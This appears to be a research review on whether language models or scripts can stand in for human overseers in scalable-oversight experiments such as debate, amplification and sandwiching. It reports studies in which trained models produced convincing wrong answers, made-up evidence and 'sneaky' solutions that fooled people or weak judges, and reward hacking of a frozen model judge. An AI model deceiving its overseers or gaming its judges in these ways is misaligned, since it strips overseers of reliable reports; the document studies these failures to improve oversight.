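Every model abandoned most of its right answers, even the models that improved overall. The design of the debates suggests why. Before the debate, a model had to work out which specific statement fitted its assigned belief, and it sometimes chose the one that didn't fit, which happened to be true. The debaters then argued openly from the two general positions, so the model could see which statement matched its belief. If the model was treating that belief as an instruction, the debate helped it follow the instruction. The results with a true belief also fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 went from 86.4% to 99.5% and lost no right answers.

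The wording of the prompts makes this reading more plausible. They require the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective" and ignore its general knowledge, but also allow it to change position if the debate gives strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may process these instructions as conflicting, and that the mixed result may partly reflect how each model resolves the conflict. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which corrected many wrong answers, may have given more weight to the permission to change position.

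People's answers about specific statements also follow their general beliefs less closely than models' answers do. Across the human conditions, people's answers matched their general belief 67% of the time before the debate, compared with 87% for models given a belief in the prompt. Someone can believe that supersonic passenger flight never worked and still vaguely remember hearing about Concorde. To imitate that person, a model would need the patchy knowledge as well as the mistaken belief.

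### Several judges at once

Combining verdicts raised accuracy more for people than for models. In the story debates, combining up to six people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. For GPT-4 Turbo, taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy from about 79% to 83%, and further votes added nothing. If the three verdicts had been independent, accuracy would have risen to about 89%. Repeated verdicts from one model share its systematic errors, whereas different people make partly different mistakes. Some of the human gain may also have come from variation among the debates, which Khan and colleagues could not separate from variation among the judges.

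Carro and colleagues found a similar difference. After the experiment, they put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their verdicts. The majority vote went from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, it went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not significant. Researchers who studied voting with copies of one model would probably underestimate its value for people.

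Discussion among judges also affected people and models differently. People who talked for a few minutes after the debate became more confident, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because copies in the minority often adopted the majority's answer whether or not their own was right. Panels of seven that mixed different models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Replacing a group of people with copies of one model can therefore make a harmless procedure reduce accuracy, and using a mixed panel can make the procedure look better than it was for people.

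Confidence is a poor guide to whether a substitute resembles a person, because people's confidence varied between studies. Human judges were underconfident overall in the story debates but overconfident in the COVID-19 study. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident on the same story transcripts. This affects any scheme that accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest for review. Dropping people's story verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy. Models given a false belief in the prompt were less confident when they were right, so the same rule would have kept the wrong verdicts.

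### Solutions written for a small model to check

The best case for carrying results over from models to people comes from a study that used only a model as the checker during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. They did this because they had noticed that a model trained only to get the right answer can start to write solutions that are harder to follow.

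The training alternated between the two models. The small model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The large model then learned a helpful role, rewarded for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and a sneaky role, rewarded for wrong solutions that it accepted. The small model then trained on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeated. Over the rounds, the small model became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate.

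Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions from different stages of training to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, although no person had taken part in the training. Both the clearer writing and the better deception that came from training against the small model therefore carried over to people. A team that saw only that the small model was becoming harder to fool could have missed the better deception, because the small model had been trained on sneaky solutions and the people had not.

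This is stronger evidence of transfer than a match between two accuracy scores, because the model overseer shaped the learner's output, which then affected the people checking it. But the small model was trained on correct answers throughout. Kenton and colleagues' frozen judge had no such training, and solutions in short numbered steps did not protect it from reward hacking. Grade-school mathematics may also be a favourable case for transfer. A skipped step or an unexplained number makes a solution harder to check for both a hurried person and a small model, but the two might have trouble with different things in a long argument about transit policy.

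### When the result carries over

Human and model judges produced the same full ranking of methods when neither could know the answer and both relied on the same verified quotations. Withholding the story from the model put it in roughly the same position as a person who hadn't read it. On the COVID-19 claims, where both kinds of judge brought their own knowledge, debate still beat consultancy for each, but by different amounts and with different individual verdicts. With the unfamiliar science, even whether debate helped or hurt depended on which model was the judge, how much it knew beforehand and what the prompt told it to believe. Three studies with different models and topics aren't enough to isolate the cause, but what the judge knew at the start seems to matter more than whether it was human.

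If that holds for decomposition, a model overseer should be most informative when the answer depends on documents it hasn't seen. The 2018 experiments had this feature, since the overseer could look up only single facts. If a model can already answer a question, it can choose subquestions that lead to that answer, so its decomposition would look better than any that a person who doesn't know the answer could produce. Hiding the documents would remove that advantage, but it wouldn't make the model choose subquestions as a person does, and none of these studies measured that choice.

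## Which human failures do the substitutes leave out?

A human overseer may work with an AI system for weeks, learning the job and forming a view of how far to trust the system. A scripted overseer does neither unless programmed to. A language model may do something similar to the human, but for different reasons. As in the comparisons of people with models, most of the evidence is about judging answers rather than choosing subquestions.

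### Accepting a wrong answer from a system that is usually right

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's answer when one's own judgment or the evidence would have been a better guide. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured it using 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies to real users. Paid raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of trained fact-checkers.

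An AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, selected quotations, and accepted the sentence only if every claim passed. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored 60.5%, while a majority vote of the human raters scored 71.3%. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised the overall score to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people could also see the AI's search results and quotations.

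The researchers gave separate groups of about 72 people different parts of the AI's output to find out what kind of help works. The table covers the low-confidence sentences.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

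(The 45% is calculated from that group's overall score of 69.8%.) Correct verdicts helped people, but incorrect ones hurt them enough that the net gain was too small to be statistically significant. The screen warned raters that the verdict could be incorrect. Some groups also saw the AI's confidence, which was low for all these sentences, but still over-relied on it. A bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

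A programmer could give a script a fixed chance of adopting the AI's verdict, but no single rate fits these results. Raters who adopted it 51% of the time would improve from 71.3% to 86% when the AI was right, but would score only 30% when it was wrong, well below the 45% that people scored. The observed drop to 45% corresponds to a rate of about 27%. People resisted wrong verdicts more often than right ones, so a realistic script would have to account for how convincing each mistake is.

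A model overseer can also rely too much on assistance, as some weak judges did on a critic's objections. But Jain and colleagues tested their displays only on people, so their results don't show whether the same displays would mislead a model.

### Help that stops working as people improve

In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences. The full output with verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

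Practice probably also explains part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the 91.3% came from the round with quotations, which was open to everyone who had taken part before. In the last round, practised raters with no help brought the combined score to 90.3%. That improvement may not be due to practice on this task alone, since some raters had worked on other fact-checking projects in the meantime.

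Experiments with a frozen model judge don't reveal this problem because the judge's skill never changes. When a human overseer improves during amplification, the human predictor still learns a less skilled person's habits from the older records. A team that tests a display on beginners could also choose one that makes the same people perform worse once they gain experience.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

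Deference can also make oversight look more successful than it is. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early sandwiching experiment with an unreliable chatbot. One group of non-experts answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, and another had five minutes per question to answer 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words.

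| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined verdict of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model clearly did better than people or the model alone, but they were sometimes confidently wrong. The group's combined confidence was at its maximum on 84 exam questions, and the group answered 81% of those correctly.

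The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for outperforming the model without help, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. Even so, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, so practice doesn't always help as much as it did in fact-checking.

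The participants believed they had done well by questioning the model skilfully. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

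Suppose a person knows the answers to half the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 60% of which are right. Together they score 80%, although the person never catches a mistake by the model. Once the model knows everything the person knows, this strategy gives the same score as the model alone.

The message counts are only suggestive, because a hard question can lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. On the story questions, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, yet people with the model beat the model alone by about ten points. They must have contributed something besides prior knowledge, perhaps by checking the model's claims against the text.

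A small language model mostly knows things that a larger one also knows, while the people in the 2022 experiment knew many things the chatbot didn't. If a small model had been the overseer, deferring to the large model when it didn't know the answer would have produced little or no gain over the large model alone. The human result would have looked better, but the small model's result might be a better guide to overseeing a system that knows more than people do.

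### Finding support for an answer one has already seen

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. An overseer who sees the learner's answer before checking it is prone to this bias, especially if the learner has usually been right.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on topics few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which got three of the four right when asked directly. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers.

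Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knew such answers were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Afterward, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer, whether or not that claim settled the question.

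Misleading search results could have had the same effect on someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer. Ten people did the task without any AI answer, and they averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than anyone among the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%. Seeing the AI's answer may have moved people's scores closer to the AI's accuracy of 75%, although ten people are too few to be sure.

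Half of the 106 also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, but the list did not help. Domain experts judged only about 40% of these questions likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. This is a problem for designs in which a model writes subquestions for a person to investigate, because a poor subquestion takes time the person could have spent finding the error.

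A hand-coded overseer doesn't form a first impression that could bias its later judgments. A model overseer can be influenced by an answer it has already read, and other researchers have reported confirmation bias in language models. However, the science debates suggest that assigning a belief in the prompt is a poor way to reproduce human confirmation bias.

### Approving answers that training has made convincing

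None of the studies so far trained the AI system against the people checking it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards approval. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model against a learned imitation of human ratings.) They trained small models to answer questions about stories or write programs. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

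| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitation of human verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, imitation of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers became little or no more accurate. The students spent slightly longer on each program after the models' training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not become careless. The trained story models made up more convincing evidence and were less likely to contradict themselves. The trained models' programs were harder to read, and even incorrect ones could pass every test the students wrote.

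A hand-coded substitute for the students supplied the reward for programs. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues saw that people often checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. This rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. People's verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49. A very short script can therefore imitate a human failure well if researchers have first watched people make it.

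The original explanation for these results, that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead, is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the stories. The model being trained therefore had little chance to become more accurate and could gain reward mainly by sounding right.

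Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, using full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model but kept the cut stories, although the model learned little. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense programs.

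The human measurements still show that people accept more wrong answers from models trained this way. The flawed set-up also partly resembles amplification, where the overseer by design sees only part of the material. But an amplification overseer can look up individual facts, which the reward models could not do.

### Changing one's mind about what matters

A conversation with an AI system can also change an overseer's values. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with human or AI persuaders. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI systems shifted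 it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to a human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Short subanswers might therefore help protect an amplification overseer, as a word limit stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge in the mathematics experiment. The protection would be incomplete, because the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters and an overseer reads many subanswers.

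When a human overseer changes their mind, the outcome depends on which arguments they happened to read. Simulated clients with fixed requirements leave out this effect. The change isn't necessarily a mistake, because the person may have learned something relevant. An argument may change a frozen model's answers within one conversation, but the change doesn't carry over to the next unless the model keeps a record, whereas a person may bring the new view to every later question.

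People also start from different values. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with a proposal and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Two overseers could therefore read the same subanswers and end up further apart or closer together than they began, which a script with one fixed set of priorities can't reproduce.

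Fact-checking rules can hide such disagreements. Jain and colleagues told raters to count an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held, and they scored "disputed" ratings as "inaccurate". These rules make it possible to score the answers, but someone still has to decide which opinions are reasonable. In a comparison of transit designs, that decision could be most of the overseer's work.

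### Overload, slips and paid work

People may stop paying attention when they have too much to read. In one version of the fact-checking experiment, raters saw two full AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, twice as much text as the next longest kind of help. This help made no significant difference, whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters disengaged and ignored it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which people were more likely to trust automated advice too readily under heavy mental load. Both findings concern how much a person has to take in at once, not tiredness after hours of work. A script could skip steps at random to imitate lapses of attention, but people probably skip the longest or dullest parts, where a learner could most easily hide something.

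People also make simple slips. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people gave the right answer in 72 cases where GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong. In four of these, the person seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant, so the slip counted as a success. A script that flips some answers at random should imitate this kind of error fairly well.

Misread instructions are harder to study because researchers screen out people who are likely to misread them. Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and Jain and colleagues' raters had to pass a quiz before they began. Screening makes the data cleaner, but the people who remain probably misunderstand less than an unscreened workforce would.

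Paid workers have interests of their own. One participant in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment broke the rules by consulting an outside source. In the second experiment, at least one freelancer handed the task to someone else, which the rules allowed. A human predictor trained on that freelancer's records would imitate two people as if they were one. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating by the two people they excluded, though they thought it more likely that one was good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

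A payment scheme can also reward dishonest answers. Wen and colleagues paid students $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn more by claiming certainty, which paid $5 on average, than by claiming 75% confidence, which paid $3, or by admitting doubt. The researchers meant the scheme to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

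After training, the increase in wrongly accepted programs came mainly from verdicts the students gave with 75% confidence, which suggests they were not simply maximising their pay. The researchers suspect that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. A model trained to maximise the same payments would probably have learned to claim certainty every time, which would exaggerate the students' strategic behaviour. A script that always reports its true confidence would leave out strategic behaviour altogether.

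### What people do better

Some human abilities could make a real overseer more effective than a substitute, such as noticing when a question is badly formed. As far as Bowman and colleagues knew, they were the first to have people answer questions from the exam benchmark they used, which researchers had published two years earlier to test language models. Their pilot runs revealed recurring formatting errors, and the benchmark's maintainers then fixed the most systematic ones.

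The participants also worked out ways to question the chatbot. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking about the whole problem, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, because the chatbot tended to defend its earlier mistakes. On the story questions, they asked for quotations and searched the text to check them. They learned to trust the chatbot's facts more than its arithmetic. These are simple decompositions that people adapted to the chatbot's weaknesses. The 2018 scripts could not have changed their questions like this, and the early Claude model that wrote subquestions sometimes repeated a meaningless one unchanged.

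Participants also sent the experimenters pages of questions and comments. A person can ask what an ambiguous instruction means, while a script follows its rule. A language model can ask too, but only if the experiment includes someone to ask.

People can catch errors by questioning a model carefully. In 40 of the 72 cases where people were right and GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong, they had exposed contradictions, combined information from several replies, or both. This may work less well on newer systems. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is mistaken in a consistent way or deceives competently.

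Finally, the best people can be much better than average. A developer could look for overseers like the two unaided researchers who outscored everyone else in the main experiment, so a substitute that matches average performance may understate what a well-chosen overseer can do. Recchia and colleagues tried to copy those two researchers' skill by training GPT-4o on 72 records of their work. They then had the model write similar records for new questions and used these to choose answers. This worked no better than asking the model the questions directly. The model had to make up the web pages in these records, so it could copy the form of the research but couldn't find new evidence.

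## How can findings from substitutes be checked and corrected with people?

Researchers can correct a model overseer's average verdict by having people judge a random sample of the same items. This doesn't repair a learner that has already trained against the model. To correct the learner, people have to take part during training.

### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Researchers usually justify a substitute by arguing that it agrees with people. According to Kim, they commonly compare a model's ratings with some human ones and, if agreement passes a chosen threshold, rely on the model alone from then on.

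Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe checking model judges against human ratings as an appeal to convergent validity, in which a new measure counts as valid because it correlates with an established one. The argument fails if the established measure is poor, and they argue that human ratings of text often are. One of their examples is SummEval, a set of rated summaries often used to test model judges. Its human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, following a written definition. Later studies gave models a different definition or none, and had them score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A correlation between human and model scores is hard to interpret when the humans and models were doing different tasks.

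Some human ratings don't reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in a later session, rewording them and changing their order, to see whether the answers stay the same. These checks can miss differences in how raters interpret a term. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent.

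Agreement can also be high about the wrong thing. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had AI agents serve simulated retail and airline customers, then measured satisfaction and task success separately. Three people rated 150 conversations for satisfaction, and mostly automatic checks established whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the panel's, about as high as between one person and another. By the usual standard, it could have replaced the panel. But 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150. The panel's approval carried no information about success, and the model had learned to match it. (Only 40 conversations counted as satisfying, so the 57.5% is imprecise.)

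A judge that also saw the task and the agent's actions did much better, and ranked 25 agents in nearly the right order. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% when the rates were far apart. Averaging four judges did not change the 31%, because they got the same pairs wrong. Training depends heavily on close comparisons, since two attempts by one learner at one question are often similar in quality. An agreement score that includes many easy pairs is a poor measure of how well a judge makes these close comparisons.

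Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an agreement rate guarantees little. If a model agrees with people on 90% of items, the pass rate it reports can still be off by 10 points, because all the disagreements may go in one direction. The ranking of systems can also reverse. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and the rest wrong, and grades by its own answers. A learner that is right on the same 80% and on half of the rest is 90% accurate and scores 90%. A perfect learner scores 80%, so a learner's score could fall as it improves.

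Errors cause further problems when they differ between the conditions of an experiment. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate about 30% off. They also cite a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A researcher who uses a model judge to compare two oversight methods runs the same risk, as when using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge doubled debate's lead over consultancy.

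### Two-stage sampling

Kim's alternative, two-stage sampling, keeps human judges. A model judges every item, and people judge a random sample of them. Researchers then correct the model's overall figure using the difference between the human and model judgments on that sample.

Suppose a model passes 80% of 1,000 answers. People and the model then both judge 200 further answers, drawn at random from the same source. The model passes 30 that people reject and rejects 10 that people pass, so it passes 20 more of the 200 than people do, a difference of 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 70%.

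The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, comes from both samples:

√[ (40/200 − 0.10²)/200 + (0.80 × 0.20)/1,000 ] ≈ 0.033

The combined estimate of 70% has a standard error of 3.3 points. The 200 human judgments alone would have given the same estimate with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the model's 1,000 verdicts did not make the estimate more precise. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the model's bias, and even unlimited model verdicts would only reduce the standard error to 3.1 points.

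The correction helps more when the model and people disagree less. Dorner and colleagues also describe a weighted version, which relies on the model only as far as its verdicts predict people's verdicts. The table assumes the model's pass rate is also 80% on the 200 shared answers.

| Model passes, people reject | Model rejects, people pass | Corrected rate | Error, people alone | Error, simple correction | Error, weighted correction |
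|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 70% | 3.2 points | 3.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 8 | 2 | 77% | 3.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |

With weighting, the model helps a little even in the first case, making the 200 human judgments as informative as about 250. In the second case, they are as informative as about 510.

Kim uses this reasoning to work out how many human ratings a study needs. The answer depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. If a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and R² is 0.7, 65 human ratings are enough when combined with 2,000 model ratings. However many items the model rates, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings. Researchers have to estimate R² in a pilot study, and if their estimate is too high, they will collect too few human ratings.

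Human ratings are most useful where the model predicts them poorly, but concentrating them there can save only a few ratings. In Kim's example, a model predicts human ratings well on half of 1,000 items (R² = 0.8) and poorly on the other half (R² = 0.3). The best plan uses 33 human ratings on the first half and 61 on the second, for a total of 94. By the same formula, sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101.

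Correction of this kind is unlikely to greatly reduce the number of human labels needed when the learner is strong. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce that number by more than half. The exception is a task that is much easier to judge than to do. Amplification tries to create such tasks by splitting questions up. Predicting human behaviour seems to be harder still. Hullman and colleagues report a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 model predictions were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions alone.

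Kim's method also uses human ratings as the standard and does not deal with unreliable raters. If Bodhwani and colleagues had used it to correct their model's satisfaction scores, they would have estimated satisfaction more precisely but still known nothing about success.

### Why this cannot repair a training run

In the first example, people found that the model was 10 points too generous on average, but they did not find out which of its other 1,000 verdicts were wrong. A learner needs a reward for each answer. Subtracting 10 points from every reward would leave the answers in the same order, so training would push the learner in the same direction as before.

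Hullman and colleagues describe finer corrections that use the human sample to predict the model's error on each item. If the sample shows that the model overrates long answers, researchers could lower the reward for them. But the learner could then start exploiting another flaw that the sample didn't reveal. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem without any training. Reweighting their judge's scores by type of customer raised the scores' correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80, but the correlation was 0.68 on types left out of the fitting.

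A correction also goes out of date as the learner changes during training. A judge's bias can differ greatly from one evaluated model to the next, so Dorner and colleagues advise estimating it again for each model. If people see only the final answers, they can find out that the run went wrong, but only after the learner has adapted to the substitute.

### Bringing people into the run

In the 2018 design, the overseer was consulted throughout training. A team using a model overseer could do something similar by having people judge a random sample of fresh outputs at regular intervals. Judging 200 outputs at each of ten points in the run, at one minute per output, would take about 33 hours.

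A sample of 200 outputs has only an 18% chance of including a flaw that occurs in one output in a thousand. But training makes a rewarded flaw more common, and once it appears in 5% of outputs, about ten of the 200 will contain it. The team can then return to a version of the learner saved before the flaw spread, fix the overseer and continue. It should also sample more heavily from the outputs that the model rates highest, where exploitation is most likely. As long as the team sets the sampling rates, it can still calculate an unbiased average.

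For amplification, people would have to make some of the intermediate decisions too. A person could take over a recorded session halfway through, see the question and the subanswers so far, and choose the next subquestion. Researchers could then finish the session once from the person's subquestion and once from the model's, and compare the final answers. Comparing the wording of the two subquestions would be a poor test, because there is often no single right choice.

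Checking substitutes' findings with people works only if the people notice flaws and do the judging themselves. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. It also warns that paid workers increasingly use chatbots to do such work, in which case the judgments would again come from a model.

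When people are too expensive to keep in the loop, researchers can compromise by using a script that makes human errors at measured rates. They first need to count the mistakes people make. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) classifies the mistakes in every debate and consultancy that human judges got wrong. In debates, one central cause was that judges stopped too early, sometimes after a single round. A script could stop early at the measured rate, and an experimenter could then test the paper's suggested remedy of requiring another round after the first or after a swing in the judge's opinion. Researchers should also check that the script predicts the mistakes of people whose records weren't used to write it. Even if it does, its error rates would need updating as the learner changed, because they were measured with people facing the old learner.

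### Guarantees that allow for human error

Another approach is to start from how often people make mistakes and calculate what a procedure can still guarantee. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc consider a person who accepts or rejects a model's claim by checking parts of it. Let c be the lowest probability that the person carries out a check correctly, and q the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check. A false claim then passes with probability at most

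1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes.

For example, a person can check a claimed product of two large matrices without redoing the multiplication. They multiply the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones, multiply the two original matrices by that column in turn, and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so q = 0.5. If the person does each check correctly 95% of the time, a wrong product passes one check with probability at most 0.525, and five checks with probability at most 4%. A correct product also has to survive the person's mistakes in all five checks, and the guarantee for that is only 0.95⁵, or 77%. With c = 0.99, the two figures become 3.3% and 95%. (Both assume that the model always supplies what the person needs.)

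Small human error rates decide whether splitting up a review is worthwhile. Some reviews would take too many checks to be practical. If a person checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, picking one at random each time and judging it correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to keep the false acceptance rate within 5%, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow their reviewer 20.

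The value of c is hard to establish because it has to hold at every point in the conversation, even against a model that gives accurate information in a form designed to confuse. An average success rate from a user study isn't enough, and nobody has measured c for these checks. The paper's simulations used a language model as the verifier, and the results varied with the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 15% of a stronger model's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. The guarantees also don't cover preferences and contested judgments, which have no fixed truth to check against.

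### An experiment with three kinds of overseer

None of these methods directly tests whether a substitute decomposes questions as well as people do. A fairly small experiment could test this by giving the same overseer's job to people, a hand-coded program and a language model.

The task has to suit programs, language models and people. It could be to find the fastest route between two places on an invented rail network, described in several hundred short records of stations, connections and closures. A program can follow a textbook rule, people can understand the question, and no model can have seen the network before. Each overseer could look up single records and ask copies of the same learner up to six subquestions. Zhang and colleagues propose a study of how people review claims, and its rules would carry over well. Under these rules, experimenters would match the claims, records, tools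 and total time across conditions, assign people at random within levels of expertise, and record each check as well as the verdict.

In the first stage, researchers keep the learner frozen and measure how often each overseer beats the learner working alone, how many of the overseer's subquestions the learner can answer, and how often the overseer relies on a wrong subanswer they planted. In the second stage, they train copies of the learner on each overseer's decisions, repeating the training several times per overseer because a single result could be due to chance. People and the model then judge answers from all the trained learners without knowing which overseer trained them, and the researchers compare these verdicts with the correct routes.

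Researchers should decide beforehand how much difference between people and the model they would tolerate. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calls for an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference is smaller than this margin. An ordinary test may find no significant difference only because the sample is too small. Suppose that on 20% of questions, either the person or the model is right but not both. With 50 questions, even a 10-point gap in accuracy would not be significant. Showing equivalence within 5 points at the usual 5% level would take about 220 questions if the observed gap were zero and about 600 if it were 2 points. These figures don't account for differences between people, so the experiment would also need a good number of participants.

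| Outcome | What it would mean for substitution |
|---|---|
| People and the model both beat the learner alone, by equivalent amounts, and accept similar wrong answers before and after training | Supports using the model on tasks of this kind |
| The model matches people while the learner is frozen, but the learner trained against it misleads people or gets more routes wrong | Supports using the model in one-off tests and counts against using it in training |
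| The program's learner improves, but people can't beat the learner alone | The training method works, and the program hides a failure of human decomposition |
| People succeed and the model fails | Counts against the model, whose failures would make amplification look worse than it is |
| All three fail | Points to the learner or the task, and says little about substitution |

To choose between two versions of amplification using the substitute, researchers would have to run both versions with every overseer, because a substitute can be accurate on average and still be biased towards one version.

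A good result for the model would apply only to questions with a correct answer. For questions without one, such as the transit comparison, researchers could at most test whether the model's verdicts fall within the range that different people reach with the same help.
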